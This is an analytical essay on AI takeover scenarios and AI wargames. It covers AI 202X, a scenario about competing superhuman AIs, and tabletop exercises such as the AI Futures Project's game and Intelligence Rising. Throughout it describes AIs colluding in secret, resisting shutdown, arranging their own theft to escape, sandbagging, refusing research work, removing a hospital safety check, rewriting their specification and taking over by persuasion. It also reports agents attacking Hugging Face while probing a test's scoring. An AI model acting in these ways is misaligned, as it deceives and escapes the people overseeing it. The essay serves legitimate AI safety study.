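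AI 202X starts from a worry about the happier ending of AI 2027, in which humanity survives and a small committee oversees an obedient superintelligence. In that ending, all government revenue comes from taxing AI companies or perhaps owning them. StanislavKrym thinks this could lead to power grabs and make people obsolete. An AI that is good at forecasting would predict the same danger, and might turn against its developers because it thought their plans were bad for people.

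The timing comes from AI 2027, where AIs forecast as well as professionals by May 2026 and match professional politicians by February 2027, months before they surpass the best human AI researchers. An AI could therefore spend a fairly long time skilled enough at politics to have its own plans while still needing humans to do research.

### The players

| Player | Goal |
|---|---|
| The Angels, a series of AIs built by the leading American company, OpenBrain | Teach and protect people without making them dependent, stop other AIs from replacing them, and found a colony in space |
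| The Utopists | A life of ease for everyone, with AIs doing all the work |
| The Dystopists | Rule by an elite, which is in charge on paper while AIs do all the work |
| Misaligned AIs | Resources for goals that have nothing to do with people |
| The AI companies | Win the race, sell products, and keep a place in any joint project |
| The American government | Stay ahead of China |
| China and its leading company, DeepCent | Catch up with the United States, though DeepCent's AI may have other plans |

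The Angels are the main characters. They would give people free teachers and more efficient bureaucracies, but they consider romantic chatbots and software written on request parasitic, and would ban them or make them absurdly expensive. OpenBrain wants to sell these products, so the Angels are misaligned even though they wish people well. They also regard the Utopists' future as a disaster, though the Utopists mean no harm either.

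### How the game branches

The size of the American lead depends heavily on Taiwan. StanislavKrym estimates that a Chinese invasion would slow the production of chips for American use by a factor of about 18. China would lose chips too if it had been buying them from Taiwan. In one version of the estimate, the United States keeps a lead of about three months if half of China's computing power came from abroad, six months if 80% did, and nine months if 90% did. StanislavKrym also estimates that the slowdown in AI 2027 delays the United States by four months. Whether the Americans have time to stop and investigate a suspicious AI therefore depends on how much of China's computing power came from abroad, which nobody outside China knows well.

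As DeepCent catches up, the US government pushes American AI companies to merge. StanislavKrym calls the merged project the Walpurgisnacht, after the night in German folklore when witches gather. The project inherits several AIs, and nobody can be sure of any of their goals.

The humans could choose one AI to do all the research. The other AIs then lose, and the winner shapes its successors and eventually the future, though the humans may have thought they were only deciding who does the research. If the winner is misaligned, the story becomes that of AI 2027, where humans may or may not catch the AI in time. Otherwise, the world gets whichever future that AI prefers.

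The humans could instead have all the AIs check one another's work and design a successor together. Any AI can expose another, so each has to consider what the others know. The misaligned AIs would settle for a share of the resources, but the others might promise them a share and then break the promise. A secret deal is also hard to arrange because the humans and the rival AIs can read every message. If the AIs that care about people all want the same future, they can tell the humans and build a successor whose reasoning humans can read. But if they disagree about the future and don't trust humans to choose it, they may prefer a deal among themselves, and the misaligned AIs would benefit.

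Another branch begins when a company discovers that its best AI is misaligned. The company has to stop and reassess the AI, falls behind, and lobbies for its rivals to slow down too. The rivals add a few checks, find nothing, and quietly drop them. The company then campaigns for a merger that would include it. Since nobody knows which of the remaining AIs to trust, most of them join the merged project, along with the company's own AI, which humans can now read. The company persuades the others to make the next AI equally readable. This ruins the misaligned AIs' chances, and the other AIs, which have no reason to leave them anything, stop them from escaping. The Angels, Utopists and Dystopists must then win over the humans in charge.

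In the main story, nobody catches the Angels. They gain influence by being useful to OpenBrain and the government, and use it to bring the American rivals under control. They offer DeepCent's AI an equal share of the resources in space, and the two AIs design a joint successor called Consensus-1, a name borrowed from AI 2027. In the 2030s, the successor builds a colony on Mars that humans cannot destroy and withdraws most of the AI labour that people relied on. Almost nobody dies, and people keep their AI teachers and protectors, but the people on Earth were never asked whether they wanted this outcome, which the author calls a "takeover equivalent".

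### A bargain between AIs, in numbers

If the Angels, Utopists and Dystopists design a successor together, they can make it divide the world among their three futures, with something for the misaligned AIs as well, or let the humans choose one future for everyone. In a footnote, StanislavKrym states how much each outcome is worth to the Angels.

| Outcome | Value to the Angels |
|---|---|
| Humans choose the Angels' future | 100 |
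| Humans choose a life of ease for all | 0 |
| Humans choose rule by an elite | 0 |
| The three kinds of AI govern different parts of the world | 66 |

If the humans are equally likely to choose each future, leaving the decision to them is worth

(1/3 × 100) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 0) ≈ 33.3

to the Angels. The split is worth 66, so they prefer the split.

StanislavKrym's example stops there, but it is easy to see what would reverse the result. If the Angels have a probability *p* of being chosen, the human decision is worth 100*p* to them, which is more than 66 once *p* exceeds 66%. The split could also fail. The author asks whether a divided world would be inherently unstable and does not settle the question. If the split collapses with probability *q* and is then worth nothing, its value falls to 66 × (1 − *q*). With *p* still at one third, the Angels prefer the human decision when

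*q* > 1 − 33.3/66 ≈ 49.5%

The two changes can also combine. If the split has a 20% chance of collapsing, it is worth 52.8, so the Angels would leave the choice to humans if they thought they had a 53% chance of winning.

The equal chances are hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, where StanislavKrym argues that nearly anyone assessing an AI would expect it to aim for a life of ease, and that most leaders of American AI companies already support a universal basic income. If the Utopists instead had a 70% chance and the other two had 15% each, and the Utopists valued the outcomes the way the Angels do, they would get 70 from the human decision and 66 from the split. They would then have no reason to join the deal and could stop it by alerting the humans. The Angels and Dystopists, who would get only 15 from the human decision, would have to offer them more than an equal part of the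 world.

The figure of 66 matters even more. If the three parts are equal, the Angels value a third of the world at about two thirds as much as the whole. An AI could have such preferences, as people often do. Most people would rather have one house for certain than a one-in-three chance of three. But an AI that valued territory strictly by its size would get at most 33.3 from an equal split, and less after the misaligned AIs took their share, so it would rather let the humans choose. The post gives no reason to expect one kind of preference over the other, so the example shows that AIs might bargain without people's knowledge, but not that they are likely to.

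### What AI 202X adds and what it lacks

In AI 2027, AIs bargain with each other only near the end. In the race ending, both AIs that make the deal want humans out of the way. In the slowdown ending, the obedient American AI makes a deal that gives DeepCent's misaligned AI a share of the resources in space. StanislavKrym moves the bargaining much earlier and adds AIs that consider themselves to be on humanity's side. The post suggests that AIs could start cooperating with their misaligned successors at the level of Agent-2 or Agent-3, well before researchers become suspicious in AI 2027. This possibility matters for any plan that relies on an older AI to report a newer one.

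A weak AI also has more power in this version. It cannot win, but it may know enough to expose a stronger AI, so the stronger one has to offer it something. StanislavKrym compares the threat to mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers, because an investigation could ruin every AI involved. An AI that only follows instructions is a poor conspirator because it has no future of its own to bargain for and will try to persuade the humans to build a successor they can interpret.

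Choosing an alignment target, the goals that developers try to give an AI, is also a move in the game. AI 2027 is mostly about whether developers can make an AI adopt the goals they choose. In AI 202X the content of those goals matters too, since an AI trained to serve an elite might rebel because it had absorbed the idea that it should help people. StanislavKrym admits that the hopeful parts of the scenario depend on AI progress being no faster than in AI 2027, so that the parties have time to negotiate.

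The premises behind the Angels are much harder to accept. StanislavKrym believes that any system of minds tends towards one of two attitudes. Minds with a "colonialistic" attitude would take over the world and remove unneeded humans, while minds with an "anticolonialistic" attitude would refuse to. The Angels' character follows from the anticolonialistic attitude. This is a personal theory, and researchers have not agreed on what goals early AGIs would have. The AI Futures Project avoids the problem in its tabletop exercise by rolling dice to choose the AI's goals.

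Other premises come from American politics. StanislavKrym thinks that AI companies' training data and instructions lean to the left, that Western universities have declined for related reasons, and that a sufficiently capable AI would notice both. Part of the evidence is chatbots' answers. But the post also reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek put the probability of an American civil war before December 2026 at 10–15% when asked in English and 35–40% when asked in Russian. The author reasonably takes this as a sign that training data carries national biases, but such biases also make a chatbot's opinion of Western universities poor evidence about the universities.

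The level of detail is also uneven. StanislavKrym calculates that a launch tube on a Martian volcano would need to be at least 125 kilometres long, but doesn't explain how three AIs would agree to divide the Earth or what they would tell the people living there. When the Angels need DeepCent's AI to accept their offer, the author has them conclude that it will, since the alternative is exposure, and it later does. Someone playing DeepCent's AI could have asked for more, threatened to expose the Angels in return, or gone to the Chinese government first. A single author can imagine these replies, but has little reason to pursue them when the plot requires DeepCent's AI to accept.

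### Superhuman AIs that compete for control

In early 2026, AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, published another scenario with several competing AIs, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Steven, a participant in the MATS research training programme, wrote it with a good deal of help from Kokotajlo and Lifland in choosing the events. The scenario changes two main assumptions of AI 2027. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Steven also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AIs more persuasive. He kept the dates the same so that readers could see the effect of the other changes.

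Because three companies are competing for customers, powerful AIs reach the public sooner. In the early summer of 2027, NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it faster, and four patients die. The company's researchers discover that the AI knew about the risk. People protest, Congress requires companies to submit their models for national security tests, and NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be mostly aligned.

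Agent-4 appears at OpenBrain in September. It expects its developers to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. This gives it a place to run outside OpenBrain and a potential ally in Deep-1, DeepCent's AI. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two AIs join forces. Neither can seize power without the other, so for now neither has a reason to betray the other.

Meanwhile, the evidence against Agent-4 leaks to the press. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. This resembles the branch of AI 202X in which AIs check one another, but here one of the two, Elara-3, is honest and reaches the right conclusion about the other. Agent-4 hides evidence and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts can't settle the matter. The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has it shut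 down, though copies survive elsewhere.

In November, Agent-4 offers itself to dozens of governments as protection against American dominance. The United States responds with sanctions and an offer to share 15% of its AI computing power, but more than a dozen countries start using Agent-4 anyway. Agent-4 gains influence over their weapons, and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, does the same in China. The two AIs still put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and that chance depends largely on humans fighting each other. When an Iranian drone strike on an Elaris data centre fails to start a world war, they contact Elara-3 and propose a deal.

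Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer to leave the Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House about the offer, and the White House accepts. The public hears only about an arms control treaty, which at first shuts down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. The three AIs design a successor, again called Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. Decades later, people live under an American-led world government and travel to the stars, but three quarters of space is permanently closed to them.

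The terms are generous to the weaker side. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 valued space in proportion to its size, a 10% chance of taking everything would be worth 10% of it to them, and the deal gives them 75%. Elara-3 gives up roughly a 90% chance of keeping everything for a guaranteed quarter. Steven says Elara-3 accepts this because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, dislikes risking everything. As with the 66 in AI 202X, the result depends mostly on an assumption about how an AI feels about risk. Still, Steven explains why each side would keep the deal better than AI 202X does. The allies have no reason to cheat while they need each other, and when that need is no longer enough, they hand enforcement to an AI that all three helped to build.

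Steven was surprised that the ending was so similar to the slowdown ending of AI 2027. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He does not know whether this reflects something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. He presents the events as the ones he thinks most likely, but admits in a note that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into war, and that he let it hold in large part because that was easier to model. The ending is therefore a weaker forecast than the chapters before it.

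In remarks the AI Futures Project published with the scenario, Kokotajlo wrote that he found months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty too fast and too optimistic. But he took the pattern seriously because it comes up quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. Those exercises give the pattern some support beyond one writer's judgment, though the team designs them and may have built its own expectations into them. Kokotajlo also conceded that Agent-4 accepting its shutdown without a fight was a flaw in AI 2027, and said he had never carefully considered what two misaligned AIs might do in Agent-4 and Deep-1's position.

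In the comments on the AI Futures Project's site, one reader doubted that the public would care about four deaths in a hospital and pointed to polls that ranked AI as the least important issue. Steven found this plausible, but replied that the strongest measures in his story come from the executive branch, which tends to act before Congress or the public. Another reader thought that countries would attack one another's chip factories. Steven answered that cyberattacks would do similar damage with less backlash, and that in a longer draft he had estimated they would slow AI progress by about 10%. The reader was not convinced, and argued that attackers could also go after power supplies and employees.

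A harder question about the deal was how Agent-4 and Deep-2 could prove to Elara-3 that they had terrible weapons when their plans depended on hiding them. Steven replied that if Elara-3 refused, the two AIs would strike at once, leaving it almost no time to use what it had learned. He expected the other governments to be suspicious of the treaty but to sign it, because their alternatives were war or irrelevance and every AI was urging them to accept. The second half of this answer is weak, because a writer can make almost any plot work with an AI that can persuade anyone of anything.

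Another commenter asked why a misaligned AI would want power, when the failures people see today look more like carelessness than ambition. Steven had argued in reply to someone else that an AI with almost any goal would do better by avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. That argument explains why an AI with firm long-term goals might behave like Agent-4. But the commenter doubted that AIs would develop such goals, and the scenario just has Agent-4 acquire them.

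One reader asked why Deep-1, when it allied with the much smarter Agent-4, would let hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 into DeepCent's systems almost immediately instead of starting small. Steven answered that Deep-1 was desperate because the Americans had more computing power and would soon leave it behind, and that Deep-1 could still persuade DeepCent's staff to shut Agent-4 down. He conceded that a more gradual merger would have been more rational and said he had made it abrupt partly to save space. He had compressed the whole negotiation into one diagram, and said it was the part of the scenario he would most want to expand.

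## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise: a person plays the AI

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, people play out a scenario set in the world of AI 2027, and one of them plays the AI. They have to conduct negotiations with one another like the one between Agent-4 and Deep-1, which Steven fitted into a single diagram. The team played earlier versions of the exercise while writing AI 2027, including the game that produced the lie detector. The project's website now invites groups to run the exercise themselves or have the team run it for them.

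### The rules

About a dozen people sit around a table with a facilitator. One plays the American president, and others play his chief of staff, the leading AI companies, China and Europe. One person represents the whole AI safety community. Each player tries to get what their character would want. Many of the players work on AI or national security.

The game starts at a set point in the story, and AI then improves as fast as it does in AI 2027 unless the players slow it down. Each round lasts about 30 minutes and represents a few months. The players bargain, announce some of their actions and secretly tell the facilitator about others. The facilitator then decides the results and describes the new situation. Dice can settle a struggle between players. In one game, the player running OpenAI lost a fight over a merged national AI project on a die roll and had to continue as Elon Musk.

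The person playing the AI first rolls dice to determine its goals, which can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture. Players have ended up with an AI that wants whatever is truly moral, an AI that seeks power but respects some ethical limits, and an AI that follows its developers' written specification but also cheats for quick rewards. When the goals include following a specification, the player can consult OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, and work out what an AI that took it seriously would do.

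The other players don't learn the result of the roll. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI the goals its developers want, or how to check reliably whether it has them, so the players should be as uncertain as the people they are playing. The secret also keeps the game from ending in the first round. If everyone knew that the AI was aligned, they could hand it their problems, and if everyone knew that it was misaligned, they would probably agree to switch it off. Instead, they have to decide whether to trust an AI that offers to help in either case, while their rivals press ahead. After the game, the group can compare the AI's actual alignment with what everyone believed.

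Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in a five-hour game with twelve players and published his account in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's goals and got one that was not evil but put its own survival before the good of humanity whenever it had to choose. Such an AI is harder to recognise than one that hates people, because it can be helpful for many rounds without pretending, as long as nobody threatens to shut it down. But in a race to build better AIs, each new model replaces the last, so the AI is likely to face that choice soon.

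### What players did with the AI's goals

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly blog about AI, played in one of two games at The Curve, a conference in November 2024, and described the game in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024). He ran OpenAI as he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would. He gave the alignment team what it insisted on but did not look for problems. At one point his side took its worries about alignment to the president, but the person playing the president was busy with foreign policy and never answered.

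The human players ended up delegating to the AIs. The AIs only had to look helpful and aligned, and did not need to manipulate anyone, because a player who refused to delegate would fall behind those who did. The humans agreed on a pause at the end, but it was too loose to work.

The game still ended well, because the dice had given the AIs goals close to true morality. Mowshowitz thinks misaligned goals are far more likely in such a situation and would have led to a bad ending one way or another. The good ending is therefore not evidence that the humans played well. Their conduct is more informative, because they chose to trust the AIs without knowing which goals the dice had assigned.

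In several other games, the AIs were unwilling to design their successors, as Agent-4 willingly does in AI 2027. In one of the team's exercises, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they did not think they could control the superintelligences it would produce. Like its developers, an AI with goals of its own has to make sure that anything smarter it builds will share those goals.

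In another game, the American AI had mostly benign goals, but the Trump administration had taken over the company and the AI did not trust the new leadership. It refused to do more work on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge. Because the race with China was continuing, it was willing to sabotage Chinese progress in the meantime. A participant later called the game unrealistic because it had started from an optimistic mix of goals.

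In a third story, told second-hand on LessWrong, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know this. Whenever the Western powers tried to draw out its full abilities, its player announced that the AI was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed that the AI was misaligned. After the game, the AI's player explained that the aim had been a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

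The horrified players had reasoned sensibly, since safety researchers treat sandbagging as a warning sign. But an AI that means well and thinks its owners are moving too fast may sandbag, just like one that is waiting for a chance to act against them. A written scenario can also make this point, but its author would have to know the truth about the AI while writing characters who reasonably believe the opposite, whereas the players in the game were actually mistaken.

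LessWrong users have argued about whether real AIs would refuse to build their successors. One argument that they would not refuse is that AIs would face the same race as people, since an AI that holds back can expect another company's AI to go ahead. Developers also favour AIs that are productive at research, and an AI is more productive if it believes that its successor will share its goals, whether or not that is true. A counterargument is that people race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is. More capable AIs would be less unsure, and might find it easier to agree to stop.

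Another objection is that an AI only slightly smarter than people might solve the problem of control and then have no reason to wait. But it would first have to work on that problem instead of the research its owners had ordered, which would already be a kind of refusal. The games can't settle the question, because many of the people who play the AI have spent years worrying that humans will build something they cannot control, and they may have brought that worry into the role.

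### Two games about a pause

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, compared two games that differed mainly in which government was worried about AI. The humans easily won the first, which resembled Plan A, the course of events recommended in *AI 2040*. In that game, the American government was more competent and more alarmed than the players expect the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible.

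In the second game, "Optimal China", China was the competent and alarmed government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The people playing the AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributes the difference to what each country can expect without a deal. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad, and would probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. Because China would probably lose, it will accept almost any treaty that gives it a share of the future. When China's player made a counterproposal to the American plan, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it. In the second game, the American government and the leading company did not care about the risk, so China had nothing to offer them.

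A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the Americans believe. Let *p* be the probability, in the president's opinion, that racing ends in an AI takeover. Suppose that the United States wins 95% of the races that don't end that way, that a treaty removes the risk, and that a country values the future in proportion to its share. Racing is then worth 95 × (1 − *p*) to the United States, where the whole future is worth 100. A treaty that gives China *s* percent is worth 100 − *s*, so the president should sign if

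*s* < 5 + 95*p*

If the president thinks a takeover is 60% likely, the United States should be willing to give up as much as 62% of the future, but less than 10% if the president puts the risk at 5%. The formula does not include China's fears. Even in the second case, China would do better with an 8% share than by racing, but a government that will not tolerate American dominance cannot accept that share.

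This argument is stronger evidence than the two results, which depend on the AI's goals and the players' skill. The goals are drawn anew for each game, and the AI in the second game was very keen on power. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed for a deal earlier. The game started about nine months before superintelligence, which is only three rounds if each represents three months.

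If the humans had an even chance of winning any game, no matter which government was worried, two games would end differently half the time. With three games of each kind, the humans might win all three of one kind and lose all three of the other. Three wins and three losses can fall in 20 orders, and two of those produce this split, so chance alone would produce it in 10% of cases with three wins and three losses. With four games of each kind, the equivalent figure is 2 in 70, or about 3%. Those eight games, at five hours each with a dozen people, would take 480 person-hours.

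Two games can still show how something might go wrong. In "Optimal China", the American companies tested their AI for outrageous behaviour, which its ethical limits already ruled out, and so missed its desire for power. The game also showed how an obedient AI can become dangerous. It may persuade the people who write its specification to change it to match the AI's values. The AI can then follow its instructions faithfully and still get what it wants.

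At another point, missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip production more important. If the world's stock of chips equals 24 months of production, one month's output adds about 4% to it. If strikes destroy three quarters of the stock, the same output adds 17%.

The indifference of the American company in the second game is plausible. According to *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, Kokotajlo recently asked an audience of about a hundred people, around 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it had fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were that it would be three months ahead and would give up a third of that lead, or about one month.

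There seems to be no published count of how all the exercises ended, in 2026 or before. The reported games are a poor substitute because people are more likely to write about a game with a surprising turn. Even a complete count would partly measure the organisers' own assumptions. Suppose that the dice produce an aligned AI in 30% of games, that the humans always do well in those, and that they do well in 20% of the rest:

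0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%

If the organisers changed the 30% to 50%, the humans would do well in 60% of games without playing any better. The members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at between 10% and 30%, according to Qubit. Counting game results could not confirm that estimate, because the team also sets the odds for the dice. It would be more useful to count the games separately for each kind of AI and record how often the humans guessed which kind they had.

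### Playing something smarter than oneself

Adler admits that he is not a superintelligence. His plans were probably all worse than those a real one would make, and the AI he was playing should have surpassed his abilities early in the game. Players also have much less time to think than the AIs they play. The AIs in the lie-detector game thought about 50 times as fast as people, so one copy would do more than twelve years of thinking in a round that represents three months, while its player has half an hour.

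Some evidence suggests that players miss good moves. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, and a LessWrong user asked why Agent-4 does nothing about it. Agent-4 ran the company's computer security and could have seen the investigation coming. It might have prepared an escape route, let a competitor steal it in a way that looked like an accident, or leaked damaging facts about the people who wanted to stop it.

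One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection the team had received. He doubted that these moves were as safe for Agent-4 as the critic thought, but said that none of them had come up in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Schelling's argument favours opponents, but here a single reader of a written scenario found three moves that the AI's players had missed. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Agent-4 does let hackers steal a copy.

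The organisers handle the problem mainly through the rules. The AI's player does not have to be brilliant at research or hacking, because AI 2027's timetable determines how capable the AI is, and the facilitator judges whether a plan would work for an AI of that ability. A player can have the AI persuade a minister without knowing what the AI would say.

This replaces one source of error with two opposing ones. The AI's strategy comes from a human, so it is probably too weak, while its abilities come from a ruling and may be too strong. Kwa is not sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as they are in these exercises. Mowshowitz noticed that the outcome depended heavily on when the AIs became superhumanly persuasive. He is confident that they will at some point, because a machine could imitate the best human persuaders, pick up every signal, and rehearse a conversation with simulated people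 before having it. But he grants that when this will happen relative to other abilities is a fair question, and a game's facilitator has to choose a date.

The problem matters less if the decisive moves come early. In Kwa's account, AIs can in effect take over by persuasion when they are very good at it but not yet superhuman. By then everyone with power needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs use every conflict among humans to advance their own goals. If a human player can win from that position, a smarter AI with the same goals and abilities presumably could too.

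When the humans defeat an AI that is superintelligent in the game, they may only have defeated the person playing it, so their win doesn't show that humans could defeat a real superintelligence. This doubt applies less to Kwa's first game, because a pause that holds stops the AI before it becomes much smarter than its player.

Other people have suggested replacing the lone player. One suggestion is an online audience that plays the AI together, since a crowd can consider far more options in half an hour than one person can. A reader of *AI 92 Behind the Curve* thought the exercise missed a chance to have AIs play the AIs. Researchers have done this in other games.

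### One player for a thousand agents

A person who plays an AI represents a model that may be running as millions of copies. One reader of Kwa's account doubted that the copies would all have the same goals. Copies share the same training, but their goals may come mostly from the system prompt, the standing instructions given by the people who use them, and the goals from training would then work more like limits. On this view, the world will contain thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, and a game with one to four AIs leaves out most of the possible conflicts.

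The reply was that power is concentrated, even though goals may be scattered. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same system prompt, and they made up 20% of the world's AIs at the start of the game and a little over half at one point. The five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the computing power, the money and the access to powerful people. The other AIs could do little more than cause trouble and issue warnings.

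The AI's player did act out some of the differences. AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict, and during a power struggle at an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. The public had access to the most advanced AIs for part of the game. This did not change the outcome, though it might have if there had been a pause.

A real case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents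 were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

The incident partly supports both sides of the argument. Hundreds of agents that should have worked separately acted together, so treating many copies as one player is not absurd. But about 500 agents, or 42%, did not join the attack. A single player deciding for all 1,200 would probably have made all of them attack or none.

A game with only one AI role also has no player to decide what the other 500 copies do next, including whether any of them warns a human. This matters for the same reason as in AI 202X, where a weak AI has power because it can expose a stronger one. An organiser could have a second player control the copies that stay out, and give that player a separate goal and the right to speak to the humans in private.

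### Three variants

The AI Futures Project's exercise gives the AI to one person and the humans to everybody else. Other games have divided the roles differently.

| Game | Players | Who plays the AI | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's exercise | About 12 | Usually one person | Five hours or more |
| The Treacherous Turn (2023) | One role-playing group | All the players together | Not fixed |
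| Animal-welfare game in Warsaw (2025) | 19 | Nobody, as far as the list of roles shows | 3 hours, 4 rounds |
| The Endgame (2026) | About 40 | A team of three | 1.5 hours, 3 rounds |

The Treacherous Turn reverses the exercise. The players collectively act as one misaligned AI in the modern world, and the game master controls the humans who oppose them (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*). The game began as a project that Kokotajlo mentored at AI Safety Camp, a training programme. In the starter scenario, the AI was built to play games and finds itself in an unfamiliar one, where it scores points for expressions of human happiness. The players therefore have to work out how an AI could score well without making anyone's life better. A web tool tracks the AI's upgrades and long computations.

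Several people planning together can play a superintelligence better than one person with half an hour. But a single game master plays all the humans, so they cannot surprise one another the way a president and a chief executive can when different people play them. The game is therefore better for exploring what an AI might try than how governments would respond. Kokotajlo recommends it for looking for weaknesses in safety plans, though in a comment under *The Treacherous Turn is finished* he says the team designed it almost entirely to be fun, because nobody would learn anything from a game they didn't want to play.

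The Warsaw game seems to have had no AI player. AI changed everyone's circumstances, but nobody could negotiate with it. Sentient Futures, an organisation that works for the welfare of all sentient beings, invited 19 leaders of the animal movement to play the game in September 2025. The organisers had first run the AI Futures Project's exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then adapted it to their own subject and revised it again. They gave the players roles that matched their expertise, as governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, donors and the media.

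The game started in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the American government banned meat grown from cells, which froze the industry there. Campaigners in Africa could do little against chicken that was cheap and always available. Vegan employees at one AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly. After the second round, American companies had AGI, the strikers were replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

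The strike's outcome is useful to know because a campaign that depends on scarce skilled workers loses its power when AI can do their jobs. The players also came upon the unplanned question of whether animal advocates should encourage the taste for pork. China's government wanted people to eat more chicken, which needs less feed, but people preferred pork, and it takes many chickens to replace one pig.

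Both runs of the animal version ended with the United States and China heading for war and animal welfare forgotten. Sentient Futures lists this among its main observations. It is weak evidence about the world, because the same organisers prepared both runs and built the rivalry into the design. The organisers warn that the game was not a prediction and was only as good as the players' understanding of their characters. One participant thought the animal groups were badly underprepared. The organisers said that if they ran the game again, they would make players focus more on animals and less on the AI race.

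D. Scott Phoenix designed The Endgame to present to AI executives at a conference, and about 40 people tested it in Berkeley. Teams of three played OpenAI, the American government, "Capital", "the Public" and the AI, among others. Some of the testers could not tell whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or humans misusing powerful AI models. Only the players' restraint and the game master's judgement limited what a team could do in a round. The United States and China were soon at war. The Public complained for two rounds and then attempted a coup, which was still undecided when the game ended.

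An earlier version of The Endgame had a European Union team, which apparently found little to do. At The Curve, the player for NATO and America's other allies kept joking that they had made themselves irrelevant. Europe may have that little influence over advanced AI, or both designers may have started from the same view of who matters.

A game designer who tested The Endgame wants to give each team limited amounts of chip-making capacity, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital, so that no team can simply declare that it has built a new model. He also wants to keep the AI's abilities secret and have them grow slowly at first, then very fast. Another tester had also played the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took more than six hours, and thought they had perhaps learned as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame. This player was frustrated in both games that creative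 plans got only a quick ruling from a game master who had no time to think them through.

An unofficial game from Contrary Research, set in a world like that of AI 2027, gives this job to a language model. Five teams submit their moves in private, and the model resolves them all at once and narrates what happens next. The game uses no dice, and its designers promise that results depend on strategy, negotiation and anticipating the other teams. Results must also depend on the model's assumptions about politics and technology, as they would on a human facilitator's.

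## Intelligence Rising: forty-three games of an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which governments and companies race to build very powerful AI. Nobody plays the AI; the players decide who builds it, how quickly and with how much safety research, and dice then determine whether it is safe. Its designers ran 43 games under nearly the same rules and wrote down what kept happening, whereas only scattered stories have come out of the AI Futures Project's exercise. This makes Intelligence Rising useful for studying what people learn from playing the same scenario many times.

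### From free role-play to fixed rules

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, including Avin, first tried the idea in July 2017. Avin traces the game's development to his survey of methods for exploring the future of AI, which had identified role-play as an important one. He worked on the game with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. Until mid-2019 it had almost no rules, and players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Their scenario ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income, a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars, and an AGI whose safety was disputed.

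Most players wanted to play again. But the games differed so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns, even after more than 30 events. They also had specific questions that might never come up in a free-form game, such as when companies keep their research secret and whether governments pay for the damage their national champions cause.

In September 2019, they spent five days in Oxford turning the role-play into a structured game with set teams, scores and a fixed map of future technology. A second workshop followed in February 2020. They built an online version because of the pandemic and returned to playing in person in 2022.

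The designers had tried many kinds of actors in the free games. Actors that neither did advanced AI research nor governed it directly had little to do and rarely changed the outcome, so the structured game leaves them out. But a facilitator decided what each actor could achieve, so the results partly reflected the designers' opinions.

### How a turn works

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play an American company, usually Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, usually Tencent or Baidu. A team typically has two or three people. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slide deck, asks players to act as their government or company might. Each turn represents two years.

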